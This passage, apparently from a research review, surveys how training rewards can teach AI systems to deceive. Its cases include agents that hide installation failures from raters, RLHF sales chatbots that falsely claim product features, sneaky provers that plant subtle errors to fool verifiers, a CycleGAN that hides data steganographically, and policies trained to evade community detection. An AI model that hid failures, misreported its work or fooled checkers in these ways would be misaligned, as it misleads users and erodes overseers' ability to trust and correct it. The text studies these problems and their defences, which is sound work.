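| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −6.0 |
| Install CUDA openly | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Install CUDA and hide failures | −5.0 | 0.6 | −2.6 |

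An agent that sensibly stops leaves a log showing neither success nor failure, and a rater who suspects a hidden failure marks it down even though nothing failed. At p = 0.7, the best-scoring policy is to attempt the installation openly, although it will fail four times in five, because an open failure rules out a hidden one. This is an example of overjustification. At p = 0.3, hiding failures scores best. Stopping is not the best-scoring policy at any value of p, because a hidden attempt leaves the same log as stopping if it fails and shows a success if it works.

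In a second environment the agent installs NumPy, a Python library, and the logging is reversed, so that failures appear in the log and successes don't. The agent can accept a penalty to switch on detailed logging that proves a success. If the rater tends to take an empty log as a sign of success, the best-scoring policy is to skip the installation and get credit for it anyway. If the rater is sceptical of an empty log, the best-scoring policy is to install with detailed logging, which the rater would rather not read. An ordinary installation, which is truly best, never scores highest. In the paper's results, skipping the installation counts as both faults at once, because the rater no longer underestimates the agent and the true return is lower. The term "overjustification" is therefore broader than it sounds, because it includes a policy that offers no evidence of success.

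### What feedback cannot settle

In these examples, the training software ignores the limits on what the rater sees. Engineers could instead account for those limits in the reward learning, so that a low mark for a silent log is treated as evidence about the various things the rater thinks may have happened. Lang and colleagues ask how much engineers could learn from the feedback if they knew the rater's beliefs exactly and had unlimited comparisons.

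The rater's feedback determines the true return up to a harmless constant and a set of possible distortions called the ambiguity. A change to the rewards belongs to this set if, for every observation the rater might see, its expected effect on the return is zero under the rater's belief. Such a change does not alter any of the rater's choices, so no amount of feedback can rule it out.

The CUDA example contains such a distortion. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases equally likely, rewards of 0 without suppression and 20 with it would lead to the same feedback as the true rewards of 10 and 10, because the averages are equal. A policy trained on those false rewards would suppress errors. The NumPy example has no ambiguity. Each state has a single reward that applies in every run, and the logs that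 the rater can read with certainty determine enough of these rewards to work out the rest.

A small test used two settings of each environment, with a simulated rater and r = 1. Ordinary RLHF did not find the optimal policy in any of the four settings, while the version that modelled the rater's view found it in three. That version failed in one CUDA setting, where the policy kept hiding errors, as the ambiguity allows. According to the theory, the other CUDA setting is ambiguous too, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck, so only the two NumPy successes can be explained by the theory. The learner also received the rater's exact beliefs and choice probabilities, which no real project would have.

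If the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the beliefs assumed for the rater cause only small errors in the inferred return. When some ambiguity remains, modelling the rater can lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does. In one of the paper's examples, this happens with some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly.

### Raters who know better

The theory depends heavily on the rater's beliefs staying fixed while the policy changes. In the first table, p remains 0.3 even if the agent hides every failure. A rater who knew the policy and reasoned perfectly would infer a hidden failure from this agent's silence, and would value the hiding policy at its true return of 1.0. Lang and colleagues prove that for such a rater the apparent and true returns are equal for every policy. Real raters presumably fall between these two cases. They can become warier, but only after they discover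 some of the hidden failures.

Withholding information is also not always a fault. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that even an assistant that shares its user's goals perfectly must sometimes take actions that leave the user with less information. One reason is that the user can learn something from what the assistant chooses to withhold. For example, they might have a convention that a blank log means the installed version is safe, and the user may need to know that more than anything in the log. A user who knows the assistant's policy can still hold well-calibrated beliefs, so the paper calls this interference rather than deception. To establish deceptive inflation, an investigator would therefore have to know what the rater concluded from the missing error message, as well as that it was suppressed.

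Lang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume raters weigh up expected returns, but they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. They also show that no other way for raters to choose would always help. In one example, two actions lead to states that look the same to the rater, but the better action occasionally leads to a third state that looks different. Training misses the best action whichever appearance the rater prefers. If the rater prefers the shared appearance, training picks the worse action, which always produces it. If the rater prefers the other appearance, training picks a third action, which leads directly to the third state.

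People also don't assign probabilities to entire histories of a computer system, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead models their beliefs about features, meaning the higher-level properties that a person cares about. In an early experiment, raters watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system with a model of the raters' beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping rather than hovering. The ambiguity in a rater's feedback disappears if their beliefs across all observations span every combination of features that can occur. Nobody has a list of the features a person cares about, so the paper proposes deriving a broad enough set from the internal representations of large AI models, but it does not test this. Li and colleagues object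 that belief models specified by hand do not carry over to open-ended work by language-model agents.

### When the policy writes the evidence

Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, which leaves out agents that report on their own work, as a sales chatbot does. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained sales chatbots that could see a table of product features while the customer saw at most the price. Another language model played the customer and supplied the feedback. True utility was −1 for a purchase that lacked the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on its price. During RLHF, customer satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. If satisfaction stands in for apparent return, this is the combination from which the theorem's proof derives a fault.

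The researchers then tested the trained models on 200 people. Those who used the RLHF model rated it 3.74 out of 5 before learning whether their purchase met the requirement and 2.65 afterwards, and its average true utility was −0.16. A second model, trained on feedback that the simulated customer gave after seeing a simulated outcome, was rated 3.69 before and 3.71 afterwards, and its true utility was 0.43. The two models' ratings were nearly the same before people learned the outcome, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second model.

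A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what the RLHF model told customers about the feature they had asked for. When the model's table showed that the product lacked the feature, it claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the table gave no information, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The paper also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. That fits the theory, in which the policy knows something the rater does not. The percentages come from scenarios designed to set honesty against the customer's immediate satisfaction, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary chatbots do this.

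Training a policy to answer honestly when asked what happened runs into the same problem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider agents that earn the most reward possible under any change in their environment. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every such agent gives the answers the evaluator believes instead of its own best guess. Flawless feedback does not remove the risk. If an engineer correctly labels simple programs as working or broken, a policy that reports whether the code works earns the same reward as one that predicts what the engineer would say. The two policies differ only on programs too subtle for the engineer to judge, and a training method that favours neither may produce either. The result covers only methods that judge an agent by its behaviour, so it does not rule out methods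 that examine the model's internal workings.

Li and colleagues instead add a second model, a monitor, that reads the whole run and flags specific suspected deceptions. A fixed verifier checks each one, and the agent is penalised for those it confirms. In the first installation table, at p = 0.3, hiding scores 1.0 more per run than open installation and half of the runs fail, so a penalty above 2 for each exposed failure would make open installation the best-scoring policy again. Li and colleagues prove that no deception remains at equilibrium if the penalties are large enough and the verifier's average score is never off by more than a set margin. With models of four to eight billion parameters, they report 26.0% better mitigation of deception in role-playing tasks than the strongest alternative. The guarantee depends on the verifier having the full record, which the rater lacked, and judging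 it well.

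## Policies openly rewarded for escaping detection

Some designers reward a policy for escaping detection, so the incentive to hide does not have to be inferred from the policy's behaviour. The clearest example is community membership hiding, in which a policy edits a social network to keep one person out of a detected group.

### Hiding one person in a network

A community detection program sorts the nodes of a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, into groups with many links inside them and few between them. In a social network, the nodes are users. Many of these programs look for the grouping with the highest modularity, a score that compares the number of links inside the groups with the number expected by chance. Companies use the groups to target advertising, but a group can also reveal a political or religious affiliation a user has never disclosed.

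In *From Community Detection to Community Deception* (2016), Fionda and Pirrò posed the problem of hiding a whole group, such as activists or police officers who need to work together unnoticed. They rewired the members' links to fool several detectors, and hoped this would lead others to design sturdier detectors. In *Evading Community Detection via Counterfactual Neighborhood Search* (2024), Bernini, Silvestri and Tolomei addressed the case of a single user who wants to opt out of detection without leaving the platform. Their method could identify two accounts for such a user to unfollow to drop out of a group.

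Bernini and colleagues treat the task as a sequence of decisions. The state is the current graph. At each step the policy deletes a link from the user to someone in the user's group or adds a link from the user to someone outside it. It may not cut links to outsiders or add links to insiders, since both would tie the user more closely to the group. The detector then runs again on the edited graph, and the policy receives its reward. The process ends when the user has escaped or the edit budget runs out. The method works without access to the detector's internals, but whoever uses it must be able to run the detector and know the whole graph, which is easier for the platform than for the user.

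Escape has a numerical definition. Leave the user out of both the old group and the new one, and call the remaining members A and B. Their similarity is

2 × (members in both A and B) ÷ (members of A + members of B),

and the user counts as hidden if this is no higher than a threshold τ. Suppose A and B have ten members each and share five. The similarity is 0.5, so at τ = 0.5, the setting for the main results, the user counts as hidden even though half of the new group came from the old one.

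The reward for step t is

r = [1 if the user is hidden, otherwise 0] − λ · (ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁),

where ℓ is the distance from the original network:

ℓ = α · (change in the detected groups) + (1 − α) · (change in the graph).

Both kinds of change range from 0 to 1. The first compares the detector's whole grouping before and after the edits. The second is the share of links that appear in only one version of the graph, out of all links in either version. Both terms reverse the general form of a reward for unseen edits.

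For example, suppose λ = 0.1, α = 0.7 and the network has 50 links. The policy's first edit deletes one link, which changes the graph by 0.02. The user escapes, and the detected groups change by 0.10. The distance is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.076, so the reward is 1 − 0.1 × 0.076 = 0.9924. If the edit had failed to hide the user, the reward would have been −0.0076.

With these values, the penalty is small however much the policy changes the network. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the step penalties add up to λ times the final distance, so their total can never exceed 0.1, while the reward for success is 1. Deleting the link to a close friend also adds as much to the graph term as deleting the link to a stranger, so a policy that scores well on this reward could still give advice that no user would want to follow.

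### How often it worked

The policy is a neural network that proposes edits to a graph. A second neural network estimates the expected reward from the current graph, and training makes edits that earn more reward than estimated more likely. Bernini and colleagues trained the policy against one detector on a single graph of 112 English words with 425 links between them. They tested it on that graph and four others: a karate club with 34 members, votes in Wikipedia administrator elections, the American power grid, and a Facebook network with 6,386 users and 217,662 links. They ran 100 trials for each setting, picking the node to hide at random.

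The edit budget was 0.5, 1 or 2 times the ratio of links to nodes, or about two, four or eight edits on the word network.

| Budget on the word network | Trained policy | Random edits | Best hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 edits | 49.7% | 48.7% | 48.0% |
| About 4 edits | 71.7% | 57.0% | 64.6% |
| About 8 edits | 88.3% | 71.0% | 79.7% |

At the smallest budget, the trained policy was barely better than random edits. At the middle budget, it hid the node in 71.7% of trials, compared with 57.0% for random edits, but its lead over the best simple rule was only slightly larger than the margin of error of about five points on each figure. With the same budget, the policy's success rate fell to 61.7% when success was defined by a stricter threshold of 0.3 and rose to 90.0% with a looser one of 0.8. Hiding was harder on the Facebook network, where the policy succeeded in 33.6% of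 trials and random edits in 24.3%.

Bernini and colleagues also tested the policy against two detectors it had not trained against. Louvain maximises modularity, like the training detector, while Walktrap finds groups by following random walks through the graph. At the middle budget on the word network, the policy hid nodes from Louvain in 68.3% of trials and from Walktrap in 64.0%, compared with 51.6% and 52.7% for random edits. It had evidently learned more than how to evade its training detector. On the power grid, the policy was not always the best method. At the largest budget, a rule that targets the nodes lying on the most shortest paths hid nodes from Louvain in 96.0% of trials, compared with 82.3% for the trained policy.

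These rates are for one user hiding at a time. If several people with friends in common tried to hide at once, edits that helped one might expose another. Bernini and colleagues also acknowledge that a bystander could, in rare cases, end up in a sensitive group without having done anything, and that criminals could use the method to evade the police.

### What later work corrected

*Evading Overlapping Community Detection via Proxy Node Injection* (Loi, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) describes a much simpler method, which creates a handful of new accounts, links them to one another at random and to the user, and changes nothing else. Against the same three detectors, it came close to the 2024 policy on a combined score for hiding the user and preserving the other groups, and sometimes beat it, on every dataset except the power grid.

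The trick works because these detectors assign every user to exactly one group, so adding enough ties to a new group moves the user out of the old one. This changes the detector's label but leaves all the user's old links in place, and a person who looked at them could draw the same conclusion as before. Success on this task is therefore a weak guide to how much privacy the user has gained.

Real people belong to several groups, and some detectors allow for that. Against those the trick fails, since joining a new group does not end membership of the old one. Loi and colleagues require instead that none of the user's groups after the edits resembles the old one too closely. Their policy edits the links of the new accounts as well as the user's own, and its reward gives credit for partial progress:

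r = [1 if the user is hidden, otherwise 0] + 0.1 × (fall in similarity ÷ previous similarity).

An edit that lowers the closest match from 0.8 to 0.6 earns 0.025 even if the user is not yet hidden. Under the 2024 reward, an edit that failed to hide the user could earn nothing, even if it brought the user closer to escape. But the new reward drops the penalty for disturbing the network, so only the edit budget limits the disruption.

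At the middle budgets, the new policy's combined score on the word network was 43.8 out of 100, compared with 30.4 for the best simple rule. On the Wikipedia votes, the policy scored 81.4 and the best rule scored 77.2. When tested on a detector it had not trained on, the policy was far ahead on the power grid but behind the best rule on the word network, where it scored 50.4 and the rule scored 61.9.

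Bernini and colleagues used reinforcement learning because a link is either present or absent, which leaves no gradient for ordinary optimisation to follow. *Community Membership Hiding via Gradient-based Optimization* (Loi and colleagues, 2025) reformulates the problem so that a gradient exists. The method it describes follows that gradient to adjust the user's links, guided by a shortlist of edits that look promising from the network's structure. Finding edits that hide a user's membership therefore doesn't require trial and error.

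Some groups are harder to hide than others. In *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks*, Manatova, Moriano and Camp (2026) tried to hide groups from neural networks that read facts about each node as well as its links. The networks easily rediscovered groups that had few outside links or whose members differed sharply from their neighbours. Rewiring links alone did little to hide such groups, and they gained most when the researchers also altered some of the recorded facts. *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025) treats hiding and detection as a game, and studies how to make detectors more robust as well as how to fool them.

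Researchers have also trained policies to evade security detectors, and there too the reward pays for the detector's failure.

### Hiding a destination

A policy can also hide what it is trying to achieve. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) consider an agent that travels to one of several possible destinations while an observer tries to guess which. They suggest a reward for each step of

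(1 − ω) · r + ω · d,

where r is the ordinary reward for reaching the real destination, d measures how misled the observer is, and ω sets the weight on deception. Calculating d takes a model of how the observer reasons, and the best policy under a wrong model may not fool the real observer.

Liu and colleagues therefore do not train on this reward. Instead, they use a fixed rule to combine separate sets of learned values, one for each destination. Each set estimates how much future reward each move offers to an agent going to that destination. Their ambiguity model is limited to moves that make progress toward the real destination. Among these, it picks the move that keeps the observer's estimated probabilities for the destinations as even as possible, ignoring decoys that are no longer plausible. Their irrationality model gives some weight to moves that are poor for every destination, which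 give the observer little evidence about where the agent is going.

The researchers first tested both models on an observer program that did not expect deception. At each step they took the probability the program assigned to the most likely decoy, subtracted the probability it assigned to the real destination, and averaged the result over the path. The average was −0.24 for an honest agent and −0.16 for the ambiguity model. For the irrationality model it was −0.13 at a low setting and −0.009 at a higher one. The real destination was still ahead on average in every case, but by less for the deceptive agents. At the higher setting, some of the irrationality model's paths were more than four times as long as the honest ones.

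Liu and colleagues then showed partial routes to 69 people, after warning them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the route, people's guesses were close to random even for the honest agent. The deceptive agents still misled people after three quarters of the route, when the observer program ranked the real destination as most likely. These agents were more effective with five possible destinations than with three. With three destinations, people were slightly more accurate about the ambiguous agent than about the honest one at the three-quarter point. The difference was less than three points, and Liu and colleagues mostly attribute it to noise.

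The warning also seems to have made people misjudge the honest agent. Early in its route, they rated a decoy above the real destination on average, presumably because they suspected a feint. That fits the installation example, in which a more suspicious rater marked down an agent that had nothing to hide. The participants earned four dollars for the whole task, and people with more at stake might guess better.

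### Provers rewarded for convincing errors

Rewarding a model for deceiving a checker can also help train the checker. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments at OpenAI that aimed to make language models write solutions people could check easily. A large model called the prover solves grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller verifier scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prompt assigns the prover either a helpful role, which is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a "sneaky" role, which is rewarded for wrong solutions that convince it. Each round retrains the verifier on solutions from earlier provers, including the sneaky ones, and then trains a fresh prover against it.

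The prover writes several solutions to each problem. A solution that scores at or below their average receives a reward of −1. A solution that scores above the average receives the difference as its reward if it suits the prover's role, and the negative of that difference if it does not. For example, if a sneaky prover's four solutions score 4, 2, 1 and 1, the average is 2. The first solution receives +2 if its answer is wrong and −2 if its answer is right, and the other three receive −1 each.

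The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. Early solutions contained obvious mistakes and irrelevant remarks, while later ones tended to hide a single flaw among sound steps. In one late example, two flatmates are splitting the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and has each flatmate owing $100 instead of $75.

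The smaller verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with separately trained sneaky provers. Two of the three attacks could still fool a verifier a thousandth the size of the prover, measured by training compute, until the fourth round. After the first round, no attack on a verifier a hundredth the prover's size succeeded within 8,000 training steps. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a prover of similar ability can more easily anticipate its mistakes.

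In the main human study, 75 raters had 45 seconds to judge each solution and gave almost 16,000 verdicts in total. When the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became largely unintelligible and the raters judged them less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge with each round. By the end they were as easy to check as the starting model's and more often correct, though less often than when the prover was trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall in accuracy a legibility tax.

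The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. The paper's abstract reports that human accuracy in checking them fell over training, but that result comes from a pilot with only ten raters. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness alone could have caused the fall, while growing experience could have hidden a larger one. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed. It suggests but does not establish that errors selected to fool a small model are also harder for people to spot.

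Later work has tried to avoid the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) let one model solve the problem and trained a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check. In its sneaky role, the translator argues for a wrong answer. In its faithful role, it kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time and reached 56.9% accuracy. The solver alone reached 57.0%, and a single prover trained in roughly the original way reached 22.3%. The faithful translator has to defend the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so in those cases the reward penalises translations that the verifier scores above average. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

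A prover can sometimes persuade a verifier to accept a wrong answer without being trained to do so. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to hard science questions and told it to defend wrong ones over several rounds of questioning by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller model accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, and in 18 of 198 when the researchers also told the prover that the verifier was a smaller model. Training the prover on the verifier's verdicts would reinforce whatever worked in those runs, so the success rate could rise above these 6% to 9%. A model acting as verifier may also miss flawed arguments when a question is close to the limit of its competence, as *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns.

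### Wrong answers without a reward for being wrong

The network policies and the sneaky provers show that training can teach concealment when it rewards it, but not how often concealment would arise without being rewarded or requested. The sneaky prover's prompt even included an instruction to introduce a subtle flaw and a warning of negative feedback if the flaw was too obvious.

One variant of the experiments by Kirchner and colleagues comes closer to the case where nobody asks the policy to deceive. They removed the two roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, so correct and wrong solutions earned the same reward if they were equally convincing. In each round they trained the prover until fewer than a fifth of its answers were correct. Nobody had rewarded it for being wrong, but the verifier's mistakes were enough to produce this drop in accuracy. Retraining the verifier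 on these failures generally delayed the next drop, and some verifiers eventually prevented one for a full run of 8,000 steps.

Even this is weak evidence about ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately continued until accuracy collapsed. The same ten-person pilot found no significant change in human accuracy over three rounds of this training, so it is not clear that the errors became harder for people to catch.

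## Systems rewarded for keeping a score while altering a model or an image

Engineers who compress a neural network usually judge the result by one number, such as accuracy on a set of test images. The network can change a great deal while that number stays almost the same.

Pruning deletes parts of a neural network. Quantization stores its weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits. Choosing what to delete is hard because there are many combinations. The first layer of VGG16, an image classifier, has 64 channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern, so there are 2⁶⁴ ways to choose which to keep. Reinforcement learning can search among them.

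### The first compression policies

*N2N Learning* (Ashok, Rhinehart and colleagues, 2017) trained two policies to shrink image classifiers. The first goes through the original network, called the teacher, and keeps or removes each layer. The second shrinks the layers that remain. The resulting student network trains briefly to imitate the teacher, and the policies then receive a reward based on the student's size and accuracy.

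Let C be the share of parameters removed and A the student's accuracy divided by the teacher's. An obvious reward is the plain product A × C, but it treats the two terms alike. A student that keeps all its accuracy and loses a quarter of its parameters earns 0.25. So does a useless student that loses practically all its parameters and keeps a quarter of its accuracy. Ashok and colleagues used a lopsided reward instead:

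R = C(2 − C) × A.

The accurate student now earns 0.4375 and the useless one still earns 0.25. The factor C(2 − C) rises steeply at first and flattens as C approaches 1, so extreme compression adds little reward. Under the plain product, a policy that removes 95% of the parameters instead of 90% earns a higher reward if the student loses less than about 5.3% of its accuracy. Under the lopsided reward, that limit is about 0.75%. The lopsided reward worked better in the team's experiments.

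On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, one student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters scored 92.35%, slightly above the teacher's 92.05%. The policies did less well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. A student with about a fifth of its teacher's parameters scored 68.01% there, against the teacher's 72.22%. A larger student from the first stage scored 69.64%, but the reward formula would give it about 0.79 and the smaller student about 0.90. Although the reward is weighted towards accuracy, a large enough reduction in size can still outweigh some loss of accuracy.

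Alwani, Wang and Madhavan (2021), in *DECORE*, gave every channel its own tiny policy with a single parameter, which sets the probability of keeping that channel. The probability starts at 99%. For each image, the policies draw at random which channels to keep, and the reduced network classifies the image. Each layer then receives

R = (channels dropped) × (1 if the answer is right, −λ if it is wrong).

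Suppose λ is 9. Dropping 100 channels at 95% accuracy earns an average reward of 100 × (0.95 − 9 × 0.05) = 50, while dropping 200 at 93% earns 60. The policies would therefore give up two points of accuracy to drop the extra 100 channels. The reward also does not depend on which images the network gets wrong. After the first 100 channels, dropping one more that causes an error on one additional image in 10,000 raises the average reward by about 0.4, even if that image belongs to a rare category that depends on the channel.

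DECORE shrank one CIFAR-10 network by 64.8% without loss of accuracy, and another by up to 99% with a 2.28% drop in accuracy. The later *RL-Pruner* (Wang and Kindratenko, 2024) adds the reward terms instead of multiplying them, so the policy's reward is the compressed network's accuracy plus weighted bonuses for reducing parameters and computation.

### From image classifiers to language models

Recent compression policies mostly work on language models. Their rewards often use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a sample of text, which takes less time to compute than a full set of benchmarks. *FastForward Pruning* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewards a policy with the original model's perplexity divided by the pruned model's. The policy only scores each layer's importance. A fixed procedure turns the scores into cuts that meet the size target exactly, so the policy cannot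 improve its reward by cutting less.

Ma, Cui and Qin (2025), in *Beyond Manually Designed Pruning Policies with Second-Level Performance Prediction*, had to deal with that loophole. Their policy could end up pruning less than the target and so damage the model less. They therefore set the reward to

R = −D ÷ (share actually pruned),

where D measures how far the pruned model's output probabilities differ from the original's. If pruning 40% gives a D of 0.2 and pruning 20% gives 0.1, both earn −0.5, and the policy gains nothing by falling short. Measuring performance on a test set took 98 seconds per candidate, so the team trained a small network to predict D in 1.5 seconds from a map of the pruned parts. The map covers only part of each layer, which could leave a blind spot. But the policy chooses only a method for ranking layers and a scaling factor, so it has little room to exploit one.

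A reward can also contain an unintended loophole. *RAMP* (Gautam and Jha, 2026) describes a policy that gives each layer of a language model between three and six bits per weight. For an average between 4 and 4.25 bits, the reward formula applies a penalty of 2 points per bit above 4. Above 4.25, the penalty is 20 times the square of the excess over 4.25, which the paper calls a cliff. As printed, though, the formula gives a penalty of 0.5 at exactly 4.25 bits and only 0.05 at 4.3, so a policy at the limit could reduce its penalty by going over. This did not spoil the main result. The compressed Llama-2-7B averaged 3.65 bits and took up 3.68 gigabytes instead of 13.5, and its perplexity was 5.54, compared with about 5.51 for the original.

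Compressing a model to about two bits per weight lowers its scores more. In *WINDQuant*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) calculate the reward from 64 short text samples and run the benchmarks only after training. Their policy compressed a Llama model with eight billion parameters to 1.96 bits per weight, and the model's average score on five tests fell from 74.6 to 70.2. That was the best result among the methods they ran with a similar amount of computation. The average for a model with one billion parameters fell from 60.0 to 49.3. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the samples may not capture performance on long texts or other kinds of material.

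Other designs differ in what they reward beyond the target. *FAMPWQ* (2026) allows for a fixed bonus when the policy compresses a model more than required. *AutoPruner* (2026) replaces the trained policy with a language-model agent, which removes as many layers as it can from a robot-control model while keeping the robot's success rate above a threshold. The agent gets no credit for success above the threshold, so it should accept a lower success rate, down to the threshold, whenever that lets it remove another layer.

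### What a steady score conceals

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image classifiers at each of several levels of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. They looked for categories whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks'. These are the results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and 50,000 test images.

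| Weights removed | Accuracy | Categories affected | Images with a new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Hooker and colleagues counted a category as affected if a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. At that threshold, about 50 of 1,000 categories would qualify by chance, so the 68 found at 30% pruning are weak evidence of an effect. The 170 found at 50% pruning are well above the number expected by chance, even though overall accuracy had fallen by less than one point. Some categories gained relative to the average, but fewer lost, and their losses were larger.

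The images that pruned networks classified differently were difficult. Unpruned networks classified only 39.8% of them correctly. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, and that 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%. Some of these images had no single right answer, so a changed answer was not always a new mistake. But the pruned networks also did worse than unpruned ones on blurred, noisy or unusual pictures, and the gap widened as more weights were removed.

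Hooker and colleagues pruned the smallest weights by a fixed rule, so these losses arose without any policy searching for weaknesses in the accuracy test. A reward for overall accuracy does not specifically penalise them. Ashok and colleagues had pointed out that their reward could include limits on the accuracy of each category, with −1 for any network that broke them, but their own experiments with limits restricted only network size.

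Language models can also keep their score while their answers change. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared compressed models with the originals question by question and counted "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Six quantization methods changed accuracy on seven benchmarks by no more than about two points, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. When the researchers removed a model's last layers one by one, its accuracy barely fell, but flips rose almost linearly.

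Quantization corrects about as many answers as it spoils, even though there are more ways to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. This is because wrong answers change more often. Quantization shifts the probabilities slightly, which is enough to change an answer when the two best options are close, and they tend to be closer when the model is wrong. On MMLU, a broad set of four-option questions, one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

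Suppose a model with roughly those rates starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. It gets 30 of those wrong after the change. About 52 of its 400 wrong answers also change, and if half of these become right, it gains 26. Accuracy falls only from 60.0% to 59.6%, but 56 answers have flipped between right and wrong. Another 26 have changed from one wrong option to another, which Dutta and colleagues do not count as flips.

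Perplexity, which some of the policies are rewarded on, has the same weakness. It depends on an average over the words of a text, so better predictions of some words can offset worse predictions of others. Dutta and colleagues show that random noise can leave perplexity unchanged while the text a model writes gets worse. They recommend also reporting how far the output probabilities of the original and altered models differ. Ma and colleagues' reward uses a measure of this kind, which is never negative, so a gain in one place cannot cancel a loss in another.

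Compression does not cause every flip. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small decision-making model, describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who first count the flips caused by changing the software engine, restarting it or grouping the inputs differently, and attribute only the excess to quantization. Such a baseline would make Dutta and colleagues' figures easier to interpret, but random variation of this kind is unlikely to explain the steady rise in flips as more layers are removed.

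### When the loss matters

Dutta and colleagues found that one 8-bit compression method in their comparison preserved accuracy with negligible flips. They also accept that accuracy alone may be enough when a model's real task closely matches the benchmark. A company that sorts millions of similar pictures and cares only about average accuracy loses little if some errors move from one picture to another.

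The loss matters more when a compressed model replaces the original in work the test did not cover. Dutta and colleagues gave models 80 two-part conversations and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The models with many flips did significantly worse, although their benchmark accuracy was close to the originals'. Two common quantization settings flipped 12% to 30% of answers on the GSM8K word problems, compared with 2% to 4% on simple trivia.

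A policy can also do uneven damage that an average score doesn't show. When Yuan and colleagues removed 20% of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, its average over seven tests fell from 66.1 to 61.9. Its score fell by less than one point on yes-or-no reading questions, but by almost eight on choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. The training reward was a single perplexity ratio, so the policy had no information about this difference.

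*LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) treats the loss of factual knowledge as a central problem of pruning. It uses a language model as the pruning agent, undoes cuts that harm the model too much, and reports preserving factual knowledge 19 times better than conventional pruning methods. Models that carry out long tasks may reach a pruning limit quite suddenly. In *TAP* (2026), researchers gradually pruned a shopping agent while continuing to train it. Its success rate dropped sharply once they had removed about 30% of the channels in the pruned layers, and the continued training did not keep the agent working.

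### A photograph stored inside a map

In compression, the unmeasured changes are a by-product, but an image-translation system called CycleGAN stored information where its checker did not detect it. CycleGAN's networks learn by following the gradient of an error score, called the loss, rather than by reinforcement learning.

CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of picture, such as aerial photographs and maps, without matched pairs to learn from. One network, F, turns a photograph into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. The first demand on F is that its maps look real to a discriminator, a third network that learns to tell real maps from generated ones. The second is that G can rebuild the original photograph x from the map, which means keeping the error

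‖G(F(x)) − x‖

small. The same two demands apply in the other direction. The designers hoped that the second demand would make the map show what was in the photograph. But many photographs fit the same map, because a map leaves out details such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. An honest map does not contain enough information to rebuild the photograph.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, yet G rebuilt the dots exactly from it. When the researchers increased the contrast in areas of the map that looked empty, they found a fine pattern where F had encoded the missing details too faintly to see. This is hiding in the strict sense, because a low loss depends on the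 discriminator failing to detect the pattern, and visible dots would have made the map look less like a real one.

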